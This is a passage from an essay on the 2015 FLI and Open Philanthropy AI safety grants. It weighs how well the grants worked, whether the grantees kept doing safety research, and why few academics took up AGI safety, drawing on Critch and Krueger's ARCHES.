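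A count of papers cannot show whether they made AI safer or whether the researchers would have written them anyway. In its 2017 review, Open Philanthropy tried to look beyond the number of papers by examining the eight or so projects that had been below the cut-off before it added its own money. Judging by their first-year reports, six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. That is a decent result for projects that nearly missed out on a grant, but the researchers wrote the reports themselves after only a year.

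Howie Lempel, who had handled the grant for Open Philanthropy, said in the review that he thought the benefits of taking part had been worth the money, but he was less sure they had been worth the large amount of time he spent. The staff believed that the competition had made safety research look more legitimate and had led researchers in neighbouring fields to consider what they could contribute, though they could not say how large these effects were. They also thought Open Philanthropy's money had contributed little to these effects, because FLI would have run the competition without it.

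GiveWell warned when it made the grant in 2015 that nobody would be able to judge the projects with confidence, because the main benefit would be the long-term growth of the field. A better test is whether the winners kept working on safety after the money stopped, and several did. Russell and Conitzer were still writing about how to align AI with human preferences in 2024, Steinhardt co-wrote a list of open safety problems in 2021, and Yampolskiy published on AI risk the same year.

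These examples are weak evidence about the effect of the grants, because Russell, Steinhardt and Yampolskiy had all worked on safety before FLI paid them. Ermon's case is more interesting because his 2015 summary was about estimating probabilities accurately and did not mention advanced AI, while his 2018 project was about value alignment. FLI may have drawn him into the subject, or he may have learned how to describe his interests to a safety funder. The second possibility is the kind of relabelling Open Philanthropy worried about, and the summaries alone are not enough to tell whether it happened.

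### Why did so few academics work on AGI safety?

People have offered several explanations, but they explain different things. For example, pay might explain why a safety researcher leaves a university, but not why most professors never took up the subject.

The best evidence on pay is indirect. Farquhar had no data on salaries, but he guessed loosely that a safety researcher at a company, including overheads and computing, cost about five times the yearly budget of a typical FLI project. High pay drew AI researchers of every kind out of universities, so it is not an obstacle specific to safety work. Farquhar allowed that a researcher might conceivably be ten times as valuable at DeepMind as elsewhere, in which case moving there would be good for the field.

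Access to computing power and the newest models is another plausible reason. Leike told Transformer that his team can improve its safeguards "incrementally with our models", which is much easier inside the company that trains them. This reason explains the moves of machine-learning researchers better than those of theorists. Hutter and Kumar also went to DeepMind, though proofs about AIXI and machine-checked logic need no large models. They may have valued colleagues who worked on the same problems as much as equipment, but that is a guess.

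Academic publishing may also have put people off academia. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes how safety researchers built their own system for training, funding and publishing outside the universities. Jacob Hilton, who now runs the Alignment Research Center, explained there that someone who expects AGI within two years may feel there is no time to write papers. This is one informed person's account of a recent attitude, and it is a poor explanation for 2016, when researchers expected AGI much later and FLI's grant holders published many papers.

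Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, asked the broader question of why computer scientists had written so little about the risk of human extinction from AI. Andrew Critch worked at CHAI and David Krueger in Montreal, two of the places Open Philanthropy had funded. They suggested four reasons:

- The safety of humanity involves too many people, present and future, for one researcher to pursue easily.
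- Computer scientists were not in the habit of writing about the harm their work might do.
- Most of the relevant research also applies to smaller problems, so researchers explain it in terms of those.
- The idea first became popular as science fiction, and sensational press coverage deterred some academics.

Critch and Krueger said these factors "might have led" to the shortage but did not test them. The 2015 grants provide some support for the third. Of the summaries for the seven machine-learning projects described earlier, only Adrian Weller's mentioned superintelligent machines, though several of the methods might help with such machines. If many researchers describe their work this way, part of the apparent neglect comes from how the work is labelled. Such descriptions also make relabelling harder to judge, since the same paper can honestly be called ordinary reliability research or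 a contribution to AGI safety.

Critch and Krueger's fourth reason, the stigma of science fiction, is the one people mention most. They also warned that the subject could become politicised, as climate change has, and cited an argument that climate scientists may understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. They recommended finding out, perhaps with help from social scientists, whether AI researchers feel comfortable saying what they think. Any stigma was probably fading before they wrote. After the NIPS machine-learning conference in December 2017, Krakovna reported on the Future of Life Institute's website that long-term safety was "slowly going mainstream".

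The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers suggests that most of them stayed away from AGI safety mainly because they thought other problems in AI were more valuable to work on at the time. Most respondents accepted that Russell's problem mattered, and they had little reason to hide their views in a questionnaire. Embarrassment may still have shaped their opinion, since people rarely give much thought to a subject they find faintly ridiculous.
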